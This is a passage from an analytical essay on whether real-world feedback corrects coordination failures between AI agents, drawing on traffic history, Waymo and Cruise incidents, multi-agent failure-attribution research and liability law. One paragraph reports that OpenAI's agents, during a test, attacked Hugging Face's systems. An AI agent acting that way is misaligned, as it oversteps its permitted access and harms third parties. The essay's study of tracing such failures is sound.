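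Drivers settle on a shared rule less reliably in a simulation that is closer to real driving. Hodgson and Knudsen (2003), in *The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention*, simulated 40 cars on a two-lane ring, half going each way. Each car looked ten zones ahead, judged which lane other cars were using, and chose its own. Cars that collided were replaced with new ones. A shared rule was possible but "by no means guaranteed". It often emerged more readily when the drivers also formed habits, because habits made them easier to predict.

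The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing Young's 1998 book in *A Myopic (and Sometimes Blind) Eye on the Main Chance*, points out that the model leaves out policy, meaning people who can change the rules for everybody. The omission matters here because such people made most of the large changes in traffic during the 20th century.

### Sweden changes sides

Sweden still drove on the left in the 1960s, although its neighbours drove on the right and about 5 million vehicles a year crossed the Norwegian and Finnish borders. More than 90% of Swedish drivers had the steering wheel on the left of the car, which suits driving on the right. To see past a lorry before overtaking, they had to pull out into the oncoming lane, and there were many head-on collisions on narrow roads.

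No driver could make the switch to the right alone, and in Sweden's 1955 referendum about 83% voted to stay on the left. Parliament decided on the change anyway in 1963 and allowed four years to prepare. Early on 3 September 1967, all vehicles on the road had to stop, cross carefully to the other side and wait until five o'clock before driving on.

On the Monday after the switch there were 125 reported accidents, none of them fatal, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays. Road deaths fell from 1,313 in 1966 to 1,077 in 1967, but rose again to 1,262 in 1968. If driving on the right were much safer in itself, the improvement should have lasted. It is more likely that drivers who didn't trust one another slowed down, as the temporary speed limits also required, and paid attention until the new rule felt normal.

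Nearly 8 million people replaced a deep habit in one morning without a disaster, which can give a sceptic some comfort. But the government overruled the drivers, who had not been moving towards the change themselves. It also chose the exact time and moved the signs and bus stops. Iceland changed sides the next year, under a law passed in 1965. Okinawa had driven on the right under American control. It went back to the left in 1978, six years after its return to Japan, because a treaty allows each country only one side of the road.

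### Britain's roundabouts

Drivers' interests align almost completely on keeping to the same side of the road. Most other traffic rules determine who goes first, where drivers' interests partly conflict.

Until 1966 Britain had no general rule on who had priority at a roundabout, and cars already going round often had to give way to cars coming in. This works in light traffic, but in heavy traffic cars stop on the roundabout to let others join and block the exits behind them. More cars then enter until nobody can reach an exit. In November 1966 the government gave priority to traffic already on the roundabout, so new arrivals had to wait outside, where their queue did not block the exits.

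Drivers met the jams every day, but experience alone hadn't produced the better rule. A driver who waited at the entrance lost time while others pushed in, and everyone shared the benefit of a clear ring. Roundabouts like this were a mixed-motive setting, and Young's model suggests why such a group could get stuck. Frank Blackmore, an engineer at the government's Road Research Laboratory, led the development of the modern British roundabout, whose layout also slows cars as they approach. This report counts his work as outside effort because no driver or carmaker would have made money from it. American engineers had similar trouble with their older traffic circles and largely stopped building them.

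### Crashes and the American rules

American road deaths rose from about 1,600 in 1910 to about 12,000 in 1920 and 31,000 in 1930. Between 1910 and 1920 the number of cars grew roughly twentyfold, so deaths per car fell by more than half. Drivers, carmakers and road builders evidently learned a lot without national rules.

Many of the people killed were pedestrians, often children, who had no say in which cars people bought. In 1924 Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called a national conference on street and highway safety, which led to a model law, the Uniform Vehicle Code, in 1926. States could choose whether to use the code, and none adopted all of it. Some copied parts, and others wrote their own rules on the same subjects. The rules that emerged also favored drivers. A model city ordinance of 1928 required pedestrians to give way to cars except at crossings.

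Two federal laws followed in 1966. The Highway Safety Act required every state to use substantially similar signs, signals and road markings, four decades after the voluntary code. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act allowed the federal government to set safety standards for new cars. Seat belts show why such standards mattered. Ford sold belts as an option in the mid-1950s, but few buyers wanted them, even though belts protect the buyer. They became standard equipment after first states and then the federal government required them.

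The table shows how the death rate has changed since the first year with comparable figures:

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | about 13,300 | about 24 |
| 1966 | about 50,900 | 5.5 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 |

The 2025 rate is the second lowest since the current record began in 1975, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (2026) gives the latest official figure, 1.02 for the first half of 2026. That is a small improvement on 1.05 in the first half of 2025, which is the fair comparison because the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than in the second.

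### Who deserves the credit

The choice of a side explains none of this fall, because Americans already kept right in 1921, when the rate was more than 20 times what it is now. I think it is largely correct that once everyone shared this one rule, failures to coordinate on a side became so rare that other causes of death took over. The later safety record is therefore a poor illustration of drivers learning to coordinate.

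The 1966 laws don't stand out in the long trend either. The rate fell by about 3.2% a year from 1921 to 1966 and by about 2.7% a year afterwards. Perhaps the early improvements were the easy ones and the rate would have levelled off without federal standards, but the trend alone can't show that.

The evidence on vehicles is better. Government researchers estimated in 2015 that seat belts, airbags, better brakes and other safety technology had saved about 27,600 lives in 2012, a year in which about 33,800 people died in crashes. Without that technology, the death rate would have been about 2.1 instead of 1.14. On these figures, vehicle technology accounts for the fall from 2.1 to 1.14, and everything else, including roads, medicine and traffic law, accounts for the fall from 5.5 to 2.1.

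The causes can't be separated more cleanly because they work together. Seat belts account for more than half the lives that vehicle technology saved between 1960 and 2012, but they only work when worn, and laws persuaded many more people to wear them. Better emergency care saves people whatever caused the crash. Motorways with a central barrier prevent head-on collisions by removing the need to coordinate, and engineers rather than drivers designed them.

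Many of the remaining road deaths involve drivers who knew the rules and broke them, rather than a failure to coordinate. Potter reports that 11,904 of the 39,254 deaths in 2024 involved a drunk driver and 11,288 involved speeding, with some deaths presumably counted in both groups.

### How AI agents differ from drivers

The sceptic's best point is that AI agents can be corrected faster than drivers. Sweden needed four years to prepare for one change in driving habits, while a developer can update every copy of an agent overnight. Changes to cars are also slow. American regulators have just given carmakers two more years to fit automatic emergency braking to new cars, although they estimate that the requirement would prevent 362 deaths once fully in force.

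However, speed also makes agents harder to learn from. In Young's model, the past is a good guide because people change slowly. Suppose a driver remembers its last ten encounters, all with cars that kept left, and samples three of them each time to choose a side. Overnight, all the other cars receive an update and start keeping right. Over the next ten encounters, as the old ones drop out of its memory, this driver will crash 5.5 times on average. One message announcing the update would prevent all of these crashes, if the other cars' developer sends it and the driver understands it. Sweden sent such a message to everybody, and everybody switched at the same moment.

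Agents also have far more encounters to learn from. A person learns mostly from their own driving, but a developer can collect records from millions of dealings and correct all its agents at once. But which side of the road to use was a single thing to learn, and drivers could learn it from nearly every car they met. A purchasing agent needs workable habits for partial deliveries, cancellations, double bookings and many other cases, with partners that may each handle them differently. Even millions of records can include few examples of a particular case with a particular partner.

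Roughly 4 million Americans have died on the roads since the first cars. Failures between AI agents usually do much less damage than car crashes, so people can learn from them with less harm. But a car crash is physically limited to the vehicles at the scene, while failures between agents that handle payments or stock for thousands of firms have no such limit. The average damage from agents' past failures is therefore a less reliable guide to how bad the worst one could be.

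Drivers can predict one another partly because they have similar eyes and reflexes, and nearly all of them are afraid of dying. Agents from different companies have no common fear, but they may share human customs. Young (2007) notes that people often carry a rule over from one kind of dealing to a related one. Language models learn from what people have written, so they can carry over customs about queues, deposits and apologies without having to evolve their own. Many agents also run on the same few models, which should help them guess what a partner will do. This similarity won't help with every problem, though. Bokrantz's two drivers failed forever because they reasoned identically from identical records, and two copies of one model reading the same log come closer to that than any two people would.

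Fault is also easier to see on a road than in a deal between AI agents. After a head-on collision, one car is on the wrong side and a police officer can usually tell which. Agents could in principle leave better evidence than skid marks, because software can record every message, but each company holds only its own half of the record. A badly coordinated deal may also look like ordinary bad luck, such as a late delivery, so nobody looks for a fault. Developers of driverless cars have both detailed records and obvious crashes, so their experience is a favourable case for the sceptic.

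Driving on the same side of the road, the rule that the sceptic's comparison brings to mind, needs no penalties to last. Speed limits, priority rules and drink-driving laws do need enforcement, because individual drivers can gain by breaking them. Licences, number plates, compulsory insurance and the police all support those rules, and AI agents have little of this. Perplexity could choose not to identify its shopping assistant to Amazon, which is something like driving without a number plate, and the objection came from Amazon rather than a public authority.

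No authority can set a date on which every company's agents must change their behavior. The foundation that now owns MCP and A2A can publish a new version of either, but each company decides when to adopt it. This is closer to the Uniform Vehicle Code of 1926, which each US state could choose whether to adopt, than to Sweden's switch to driving on the right in 1967, which the whole country made on the same day.

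## What do driverless cars show about learning from failures?

Driverless taxis have to fit in with human drivers, traffic signals, school buses and fire engines, none of which their makers control. The companies that run them keep detailed records, and many of their failures happen in public. This makes them the closest real test of deployment feedback, under conditions that are fairly favorable to it. They bear on premises 3, 4 and 5: that someone who can fix a fault finds out and pays, that lessons come early, and that corrections arrive before the harm spreads. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

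### How a bad drive becomes an update

Waymo's cars record what their sensors detect and how the software responds. Engineers can replay an incident, change the software, test the change and send it to every car.

American law also puts pressure on companies to fix failures. Since 2021 NHTSA, the road-safety agency, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and Waymo's report led NHTSA to open an investigation. The agency can also demand data, and a company that finds a safety defect has to file a recall. For driverless taxis a recall usually means a software update. Waymo filed one in May 2026 because its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road but not stop. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), every affected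 car had an interim fix by then.

Waymo also corrects behaviour that never leads to a report. A car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck must either cross a double yellow line or block the road. Human drivers usually cross, and WSJ's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars now do too. The sceptical case is strong here because the passengers in a stuck taxi and everyone behind it notice the problem at once.

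### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about 2 million a week that autumn, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The company claims it has 91% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse than human drivers do, WSJ reports. A peer-reviewed comparison published in 2025 by Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano covered 56.7 million driverless miles and put the reduction at 85%. It also found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The intersection figure is the most relevant to coordination, because drivers there have to work out who goes first.

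Waymo's own staff made both comparisons, and serious crashes are so rare that a few can change the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo had 2 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 22. That is 91% fewer, but one more Waymo crash would lower the figure to 86%. Deaths are rarer still. At the 2025 American rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about one death over Waymo's first 100 million miles, so Waymo's record over that distance can't show much about deaths.

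Part of Waymo's advantage over human drivers also comes from eliminating drunk driving, which has little to do with coordination. Crash rates also leave out failures that don't cause a crash. Waymo's two best-documented coordination failures, with school buses in Austin and dark traffic lights in San Francisco, barely affect its crash record.

### School buses in Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until it finishes loading or unloading. The rule is old and simple, and school buses are on the streets every school day.

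Waymo's software also had a feature to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. Nobody gained from this error, which arose because the update changed the car's response to a bus that was behaving as it always had.

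Waymo's monitoring logged one of its cars passing a stopped school bus on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Outsiders found the problem separately when someone filmed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, also on 22 September. There was no crash to report, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of the press coverage. The Atlanta case led the Austin school district to check its own footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, but the district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch human drivers who passed illegally. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) counts 19 violations by Waymo cars by 20 November, about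 1.5 a week.

Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a correction early, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November, before Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. The fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first event Waymo knew of and the end of the update. No collisions resulted.

It is hard to say how much of this came from Waymo's own motives, because the fix came after the investigation had opened but before NHTSA's formal demand for information on 3 December. Fines can't have mattered much. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog that summarises the filings, Austin's tickets cost $300 each, so 24 of them would total $7,200. Bad publicity and the risk of losing permission to operate probably mattered more. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school-bus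 hours, but Waymo refused, and the district had no power to pause the fleet even though children bore the risk.

### Did the fix hold?

Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that updates were in place. The cars involved may still have been waiting for the update. That wouldn't explain a violation on 1 December, when the bus's lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district statement quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. The district then lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. Two or three more violations followed, according to an official quoted in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By mid-January the count was 24.

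The violation on 12 January had a different cause, at least in part. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November update could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and the person there to check it made the mistake.

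The violations may have had other causes too. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the August release, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November.

The update seems to have helped in Austin. The district recorded 19 violations in the first 13 weeks of term and five in the next eight, a fall from about 1.5 a week to 0.6, though schools were closed for some of those eight weeks. But in November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the violations in Austin's published count up to January happened before that date, so NHTSA must be including later months or other cities. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny. Even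 if most incidents happened after the fix, that doesn't prove it failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period afterwards may be much longer.

Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If that account is complete, and the summer holiday doesn't explain too much of the lack of citations, the correction took about six months instead of eight weeks. The situation was common, the rule was clear, and the company knew that regulators and journalists were watching.

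Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, which may be true. Its 24 citations are a tiny share of the more than 7,000 that Austin has issued to vehicles for passing its school buses, but a fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group met, which neither side has published. Austin's school police prefer to cite the roughly 98% of people cited in the first semester who didn't get a second citation, a figure reported in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because one person meets few school buses, while the company says its fleet meets thousands a week. Still, a fault in Waymo's software was in about 3,000 cars at once, while a human driver's bad habit affects only the car they are driving.

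### San Francisco in the dark

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs). Many stopped at intersections and stayed there with their hazard lights on.

Waymo had prepared for traffic signals that lose power. Its cars treat these dark signals as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation before crossing. During the San Francisco outage, they successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, Waymo says in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the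 traffic jams.

This can happen without any car breaking down. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 questions a minute and the fleet normally sends five, so nobody waits. If a blackout raises that to 30, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait another seven and a half minutes, possibly in the middle of an intersection.

Single broken traffic lights would never have revealed this problem, because the checking procedure, which Waymo had set up early on when it ran far fewer cars, worked each time. But there had been a hint in August 2023, when about ten cars belonging to a competitor, General Motors' driverless-taxi company Cruise, stopped and blocked streets in San Francisco. Cruise blamed overloaded mobile networks near a music festival. The cause was different, but in both cases many cars needed outside help at the same moment.

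When Waymo's cars caused problems during San Francisco's power outages, people noticed without needing cameras on buses. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026) gives the timeline. At 4 p.m. Waymo was still carrying passengers. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted its chief executive that a Waymo car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., and at 8:24 p.m. the chief executive wrote that all the reported locations were clear. The service resumed the next day. Two days after that, Waymo publicly explained the failure and promised an update that would tell its cars when there was a power cut.

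Pausing the service took hours, and only another large blackout will test the update properly. The broader problem of many Waymo cars getting stuck together has since recurred. On 4 July 2026, dozens got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

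Two state regulators began looking into the blackout. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, told Reuters that the regulators should now require proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake. He doesn't trust the company to learn the right lesson about earthquakes from a power cut, and the 4 July jam partly supports his view. Engineers can learn about dark signals directly from a power cut, but they have to think further to see that a crowd or a flood could overload the same remote staff.

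### Cruise and the missing part of the story

Cruise is no longer in business, more because of how it handled disclosure than because of how its cars drove. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over to get out of the way of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. As with the school buses, a routine for keeping out of other people's way did harm in a situation it didn't fit.

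By the morning after the crash, Cruise had video of its car dragging a pedestrian, but its first report to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's motor-vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The department said Cruise had at first shown it only part of the footage, which Cruise disputed. In 2024 Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false one. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service that December.

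John Wentworth's worry that people hide problems applies even to car crashes, which are hard to hide. Cruise left out the worst part of one crash, even though the street was full of witnesses and the company knew regulators would ask. A human driver had struck first, so anyone who heard only Cruise's version would have thought its car played a minor part.

A sceptic can fairly reply that Cruise was punished harshly. The fines were small for a company of that size, but losing its permits stopped its business, and every other driverless-car company saw it happen. I think this probably does make companies more honest, but the effect depends on a state agency that can take cars off the road.

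### What rival companies' agents lack

Waymo's experience is good evidence that one company can correct frequent faults quickly when it owns the whole fleet and all the data. Waymo knew which software each of its 3,067 cars was running and could update them without asking anyone. Companies that run AI agents on their own servers can track and update their own agents in much the same way, so they should also be able to correct frequent faults quickly.

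Driverless cars are a weaker guide to AI agents when both sides of an encounter can change. The law fixes what a school bus does, so Waymo had one clear target and only its own software to change. Two companies' purchasing agents may have no such rule to follow. If both developers rewrite how their agents handle a partial delivery, the agents can fail to match again, like two cars that both switch sides after a crash and are still facing each other. Somebody has to decide whose agent should change, and neither developer can update the other's.

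When AI agents from different companies fail to coordinate, the records are also split between those companies. The NTSB could work out what happened on 12 January because one company had both the car's query and the worker's answer, and the bus had its own cameras. When a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent order the same goods twice, each company has only its half of the exchange, and usually no third party has a record of it. No agency collects reports of such failures the way NHTSA collects reports of crashes. Even NHTSA's system missed the school bus incidents until a video from Atlanta reached the press, because there hadn't been a crash.

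## When two companies' agents fail together, who finds out and who pays?

A clinic orders a vaccine that has to be stored cold over a weekend. The carrier's agent books "storage from Friday" with a warehouse's agent, meaning a cold room. The warehouse's agent assigns an ordinary shelf, because the box has its own cooling unit and the booking doesn't mention temperature. The driver switches the unit off at the handover, and by Monday the vaccine is useless.

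Premise 3 of the sceptical case is that someone who can fix a fault like this finds out about it and bears the cost. The clinic finds out, but it can't change either agent. The carrier's records show a booking that the warehouse accepted, and the warehouse's records show a box on the shelf its agent assigned. Each company could conclude in good faith that the other made the mistake. Waymo had the whole record of its cars' school-bus failures, but here each company has only its own records.

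### Why joint failures are hard to trace

Finding out which company runs the other agent can be hard. In 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected an AI attack on its systems and began investigating. OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in a test of its own agents. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that nobody knew the attack came from OpenAI until the two investigations connected, because nothing in the attack traffic led there. This was an attack rather than a coordination failure, but the victim of a coordination failure has the same problem when the other agent is an unfamiliar one on the open web.

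Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary methods are good enough for a single incident. Investigators can combine platform records, payment trails and court orders. But each incident needs a separate investigation across several organisations, which is worth the trouble after a break-in but probably not after one spoiled box of vaccine.

The standards that agents use to exchange messages are of limited help in identifying which agent caused a failure. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) compared the records that several agent protocols keep and found that recording a lot of detail doesn't establish what caused what. For one protocol, the built-in records scored 0% on identifying the agent responsible for an incident. Adding links that showed which agent had used which message, and with what consequence, raised the score to between 83% and 100%.

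A company can't always rerun the incident, either. Language models choose their words partly at random, and one of the developers may have updated its model before anyone investigates. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposed auditing system, can replay an incident exactly if the investigators control every version of the software. If a model runs on somebody else's servers, the system can only estimate how likely the original outcome was.

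### Can software find the culprit?

Several research groups have tried to automate finding which agent caused a failure, starting with teams of agents that run as one system. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failed runs from 127 such teams in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts decided which agent was responsible for each failure and at which step it made the decisive error. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was unsure of 15–30% of their judgements.

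The researchers then asked GPT-4o to do the same. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole record at once. When it read one step at a time instead, it found the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Guessing a step at random would have been right about 11.6% of the time in the same tests.

Results improved quickly. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, start from the point where the failure shows and work backwards, following which step relied on information from which earlier one. They also look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This leaves at most four suspect steps, and a language model judges whether correcting each one would have rescued the run. The table gives results for methods that didn't know the right answer to the agents' task:

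| | Runs of up to 10 steps: agent | Runs of up to 10 steps: step | Runs of 5 to 130 steps: agent | Runs of 5 to 130 steps: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Best of the three 2025 methods | 51% | 17% | 53% | 9% |
| Liao and colleagues | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |

High scores on tests like these can mislead. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs that researchers made by inserting an error into a successful run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in one part of this dataset, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, so a program that always picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on those runs scored 99.7–100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the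 error. The results in the table come from the original Who&When dataset, where the agents failed on their own, so this particular flaw shouldn't affect them.

Missing records make it much harder to identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested software on 220 failed runs. With complete records, the software named the responsible agent 65.9% of the time and the decisive step 30.3% of the time. When it could see what each agent wrote, but not the instructions and information the agent had received, the figures fell to about 54% and 17%. A company investigating a joint failure is between these two cases, because it has its own agent's complete record but only the messages that its partner's agent sent.

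Experts don't always agree on which step was at fault, either. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts marked the faulty steps in 289 runs and differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code. The paper argues that software for identifying faulty steps looks worse than it is when a test accepts only one answer. Two companies would probably disagree more than three independent experts, since each gains from blaming the other.

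This evidence supports the sceptic fairly well on frequent failures inside one company. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods, applied to many failures of the same system, correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A developer that sees a fault hundreds of times doesn't need to trace every case. None of these experiments used agents from two companies with separate records.

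### When both companies are to blame, or neither seems to be

Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Courts use almost the same idea, the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm wouldn't have happened without it.

In the vaccine example, both companies are at fault under the test, because the vaccine would have survived if the carrier's agent had mentioned the temperature or the warehouse's agent had asked about it. The test gives no reason to charge one company more than the other. Zhang and colleagues settle such cases by choosing the earliest error, which here is the carrier's. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if it was responsible for catching the mistake, which here could be the warehouse's agent. Either rule is good enough for a developer, who needs only one repair that works, but between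 two companies the choice of rule determines who pays.

Suppose instead that the carrier's van was too warm on Friday, the warehouse was too warm all weekend, and either alone would have spoiled the vaccine. The but-for test then gives the absurd result that neither company caused the loss, because the vaccine would have spoiled even if one of them had kept it cold. In 1920, Minnesota's Supreme Court decided a similar case, in which a fire started by a railway's engine had merged with another fire and burned a man's property. It held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage.

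In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed measuring responsibility by degree. An act's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, any one of her voters could have changed the result, so *k* is 0 and each has responsibility 1. If she wins by 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before any one vote could change the result, so each voter has responsibility 1/6.

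When both the van and the warehouse are too warm, fixing one would save the vaccine only if the other were fixed too, so each company has responsibility 1/2. In the original mix-up, either agent could have saved the vaccine, so each company has responsibility 1. These degrees of responsibility add up to 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, so a court can't simply use them to divide the bill.

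Chockler and Halpern also define blame, which depends on what each party knew. It is a party's average degree of responsibility over all the situations it thought possible. If the carrier had good reason to be 90% sure that the warehouse would keep the box cold anyway, the carrier's blame for not mentioning the temperature is only 0.1 × 1, or 0.1. Calculating blame requires evidence of what the carrier could have known about the other company's agent.

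*AUDITA* calculates graded responsibility by replaying an incident with suspect actions changed. It made no errors on incidents the researchers had built with a known answer. But each added suspect action roughly doubles the calculation time, so ten more would make it about 1,000 times longer.

### Why splitting the bill leaves the fault in place

Even a perfect investigation doesn't ensure that anyone repairs the fault. Suppose such mix-ups spoil $100,000 of vaccine a year, and the carrier and the warehouse have to compensate the clinics, half each. Either company could prevent all of the mix-ups for $60,000 a year by having a person confirm every cold handover. The table shows what each company pays in thousands of dollars, with the carrier first:

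| | Warehouse checks | Warehouse does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Carrier checks** | 60, 60 | 60, 0 |
| **Carrier does nothing** | 0, 60 | 50, 50 |

Checking would cost the carrier 60 and save it 50 if the warehouse doesn't check, or nothing if it does. The warehouse is in the same position, so neither checks, and together they lose 100 when a check costing 60 would have prevented the loss. The gap between each company's share and the total loss grows with the number of companies. If five shared the loss equally, none would pay more than 20 to prevent it.

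Companies won't necessarily buy a cheaper remedy. If checking cost 40, each company would rather check than pay 50, but it would most like the other to check, so both may wait.

The companies can both save money by making a deal. If the carrier pays the warehouse 30 to do the checks, each ends up paying 30 instead of 50. Regular partners can agree to this once they know that their losses have a common cause, but two companies whose agents met once on a website probably won't.

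The economist Bengt Holmström analysed a general version of the problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). In the vaccine example an uneven split would work, because a company that bore 70 of the loss would spend 60 to avoid it. But often both companies need to take care. Suppose each dollar either company spends on testing prevents $1.50 of harm. A company that bears half of the harm gets back only 75 cents per dollar, so it doesn't spend. It would need to bear at least two thirds to break even, and two companies can't each bear two thirds of the same loss.

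Holmström proved that when a team divides exactly what it produces, and nobody can observe each member's effort, no division gives every member enough reason to make the best effort. One solution is to stop requiring that the shares add up to the total. If each company had to pay the full 100 after a failure, each would have enough reason to take care, and the extra 100 would go to somebody other than the victim. But companies would also gain more by hiding failures.

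A negligence rule avoids charging more than the harm, because a careless company pays for all of the harm and a careful one pays nothing. In the testing example, if one company tests as much as the court expects and the other doesn't, the second bears the whole loss. Each dollar the second company spends on testing then saves it $1.50, so it has reason to test too.

In the vaccine example, the court must put the duty to check on one company. If the law requires the warehouse to confirm the temperature, the warehouse will pay 60 to avoid paying 100. If the court finds both companies negligent and splits the loss, each again faces a loss of 50 and neither checks. If the law requires both to check, they spend 120 to prevent a harm of 100.

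To decide which company should pay, a court would need to know what each could have done, what that would have cost, and how much harm it would have prevented. American judges often use a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which a party should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests a similar approach, allocating liability by each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it afterwards. It warns that if culpability were the main test, companies could escape blame by pointing to their agents' independence.

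The rule also works only if victims can trace the loss to whoever caused it. If the warehouse expects that half of the spoiled deliveries will never be traced to it, its expected bill falls from 100 to 50, which is less than the checks cost. It will pay for the checks only if the chance of being found out is above 60%.

### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*, 2026). Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their damage, but not that anyone was careless.

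The Directive should make joint failures easier to trace. Courts can order companies to hand over relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* adds that if a company doesn't comply, the court presumes its product was defective unless the company can show otherwise. A victim could therefore obtain both companies' records, even if the companies had never shown them to each other. If both are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either.

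It is less clear whether an agent that works properly on its own can count as defective. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues that product liability is poorly suited to harm caused by interactions between agents, because every component may have behaved as its maker specified. However, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), judges will now consider the risks that arise when a product connects to others. A court might therefore find an agent defective if it regularly misunderstands a common kind of agent it works with.

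The Directive's narrow coverage is a bigger limitation. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for injury, psychological harm, or damage to property or personal data. A patient who fell ill after getting the spoiled vaccine could claim, but the clinic couldn't recover the cost of the box. The Directive also doesn't cover duplicate orders, unused lorry bookings or most other losses from failed deals between businesses.

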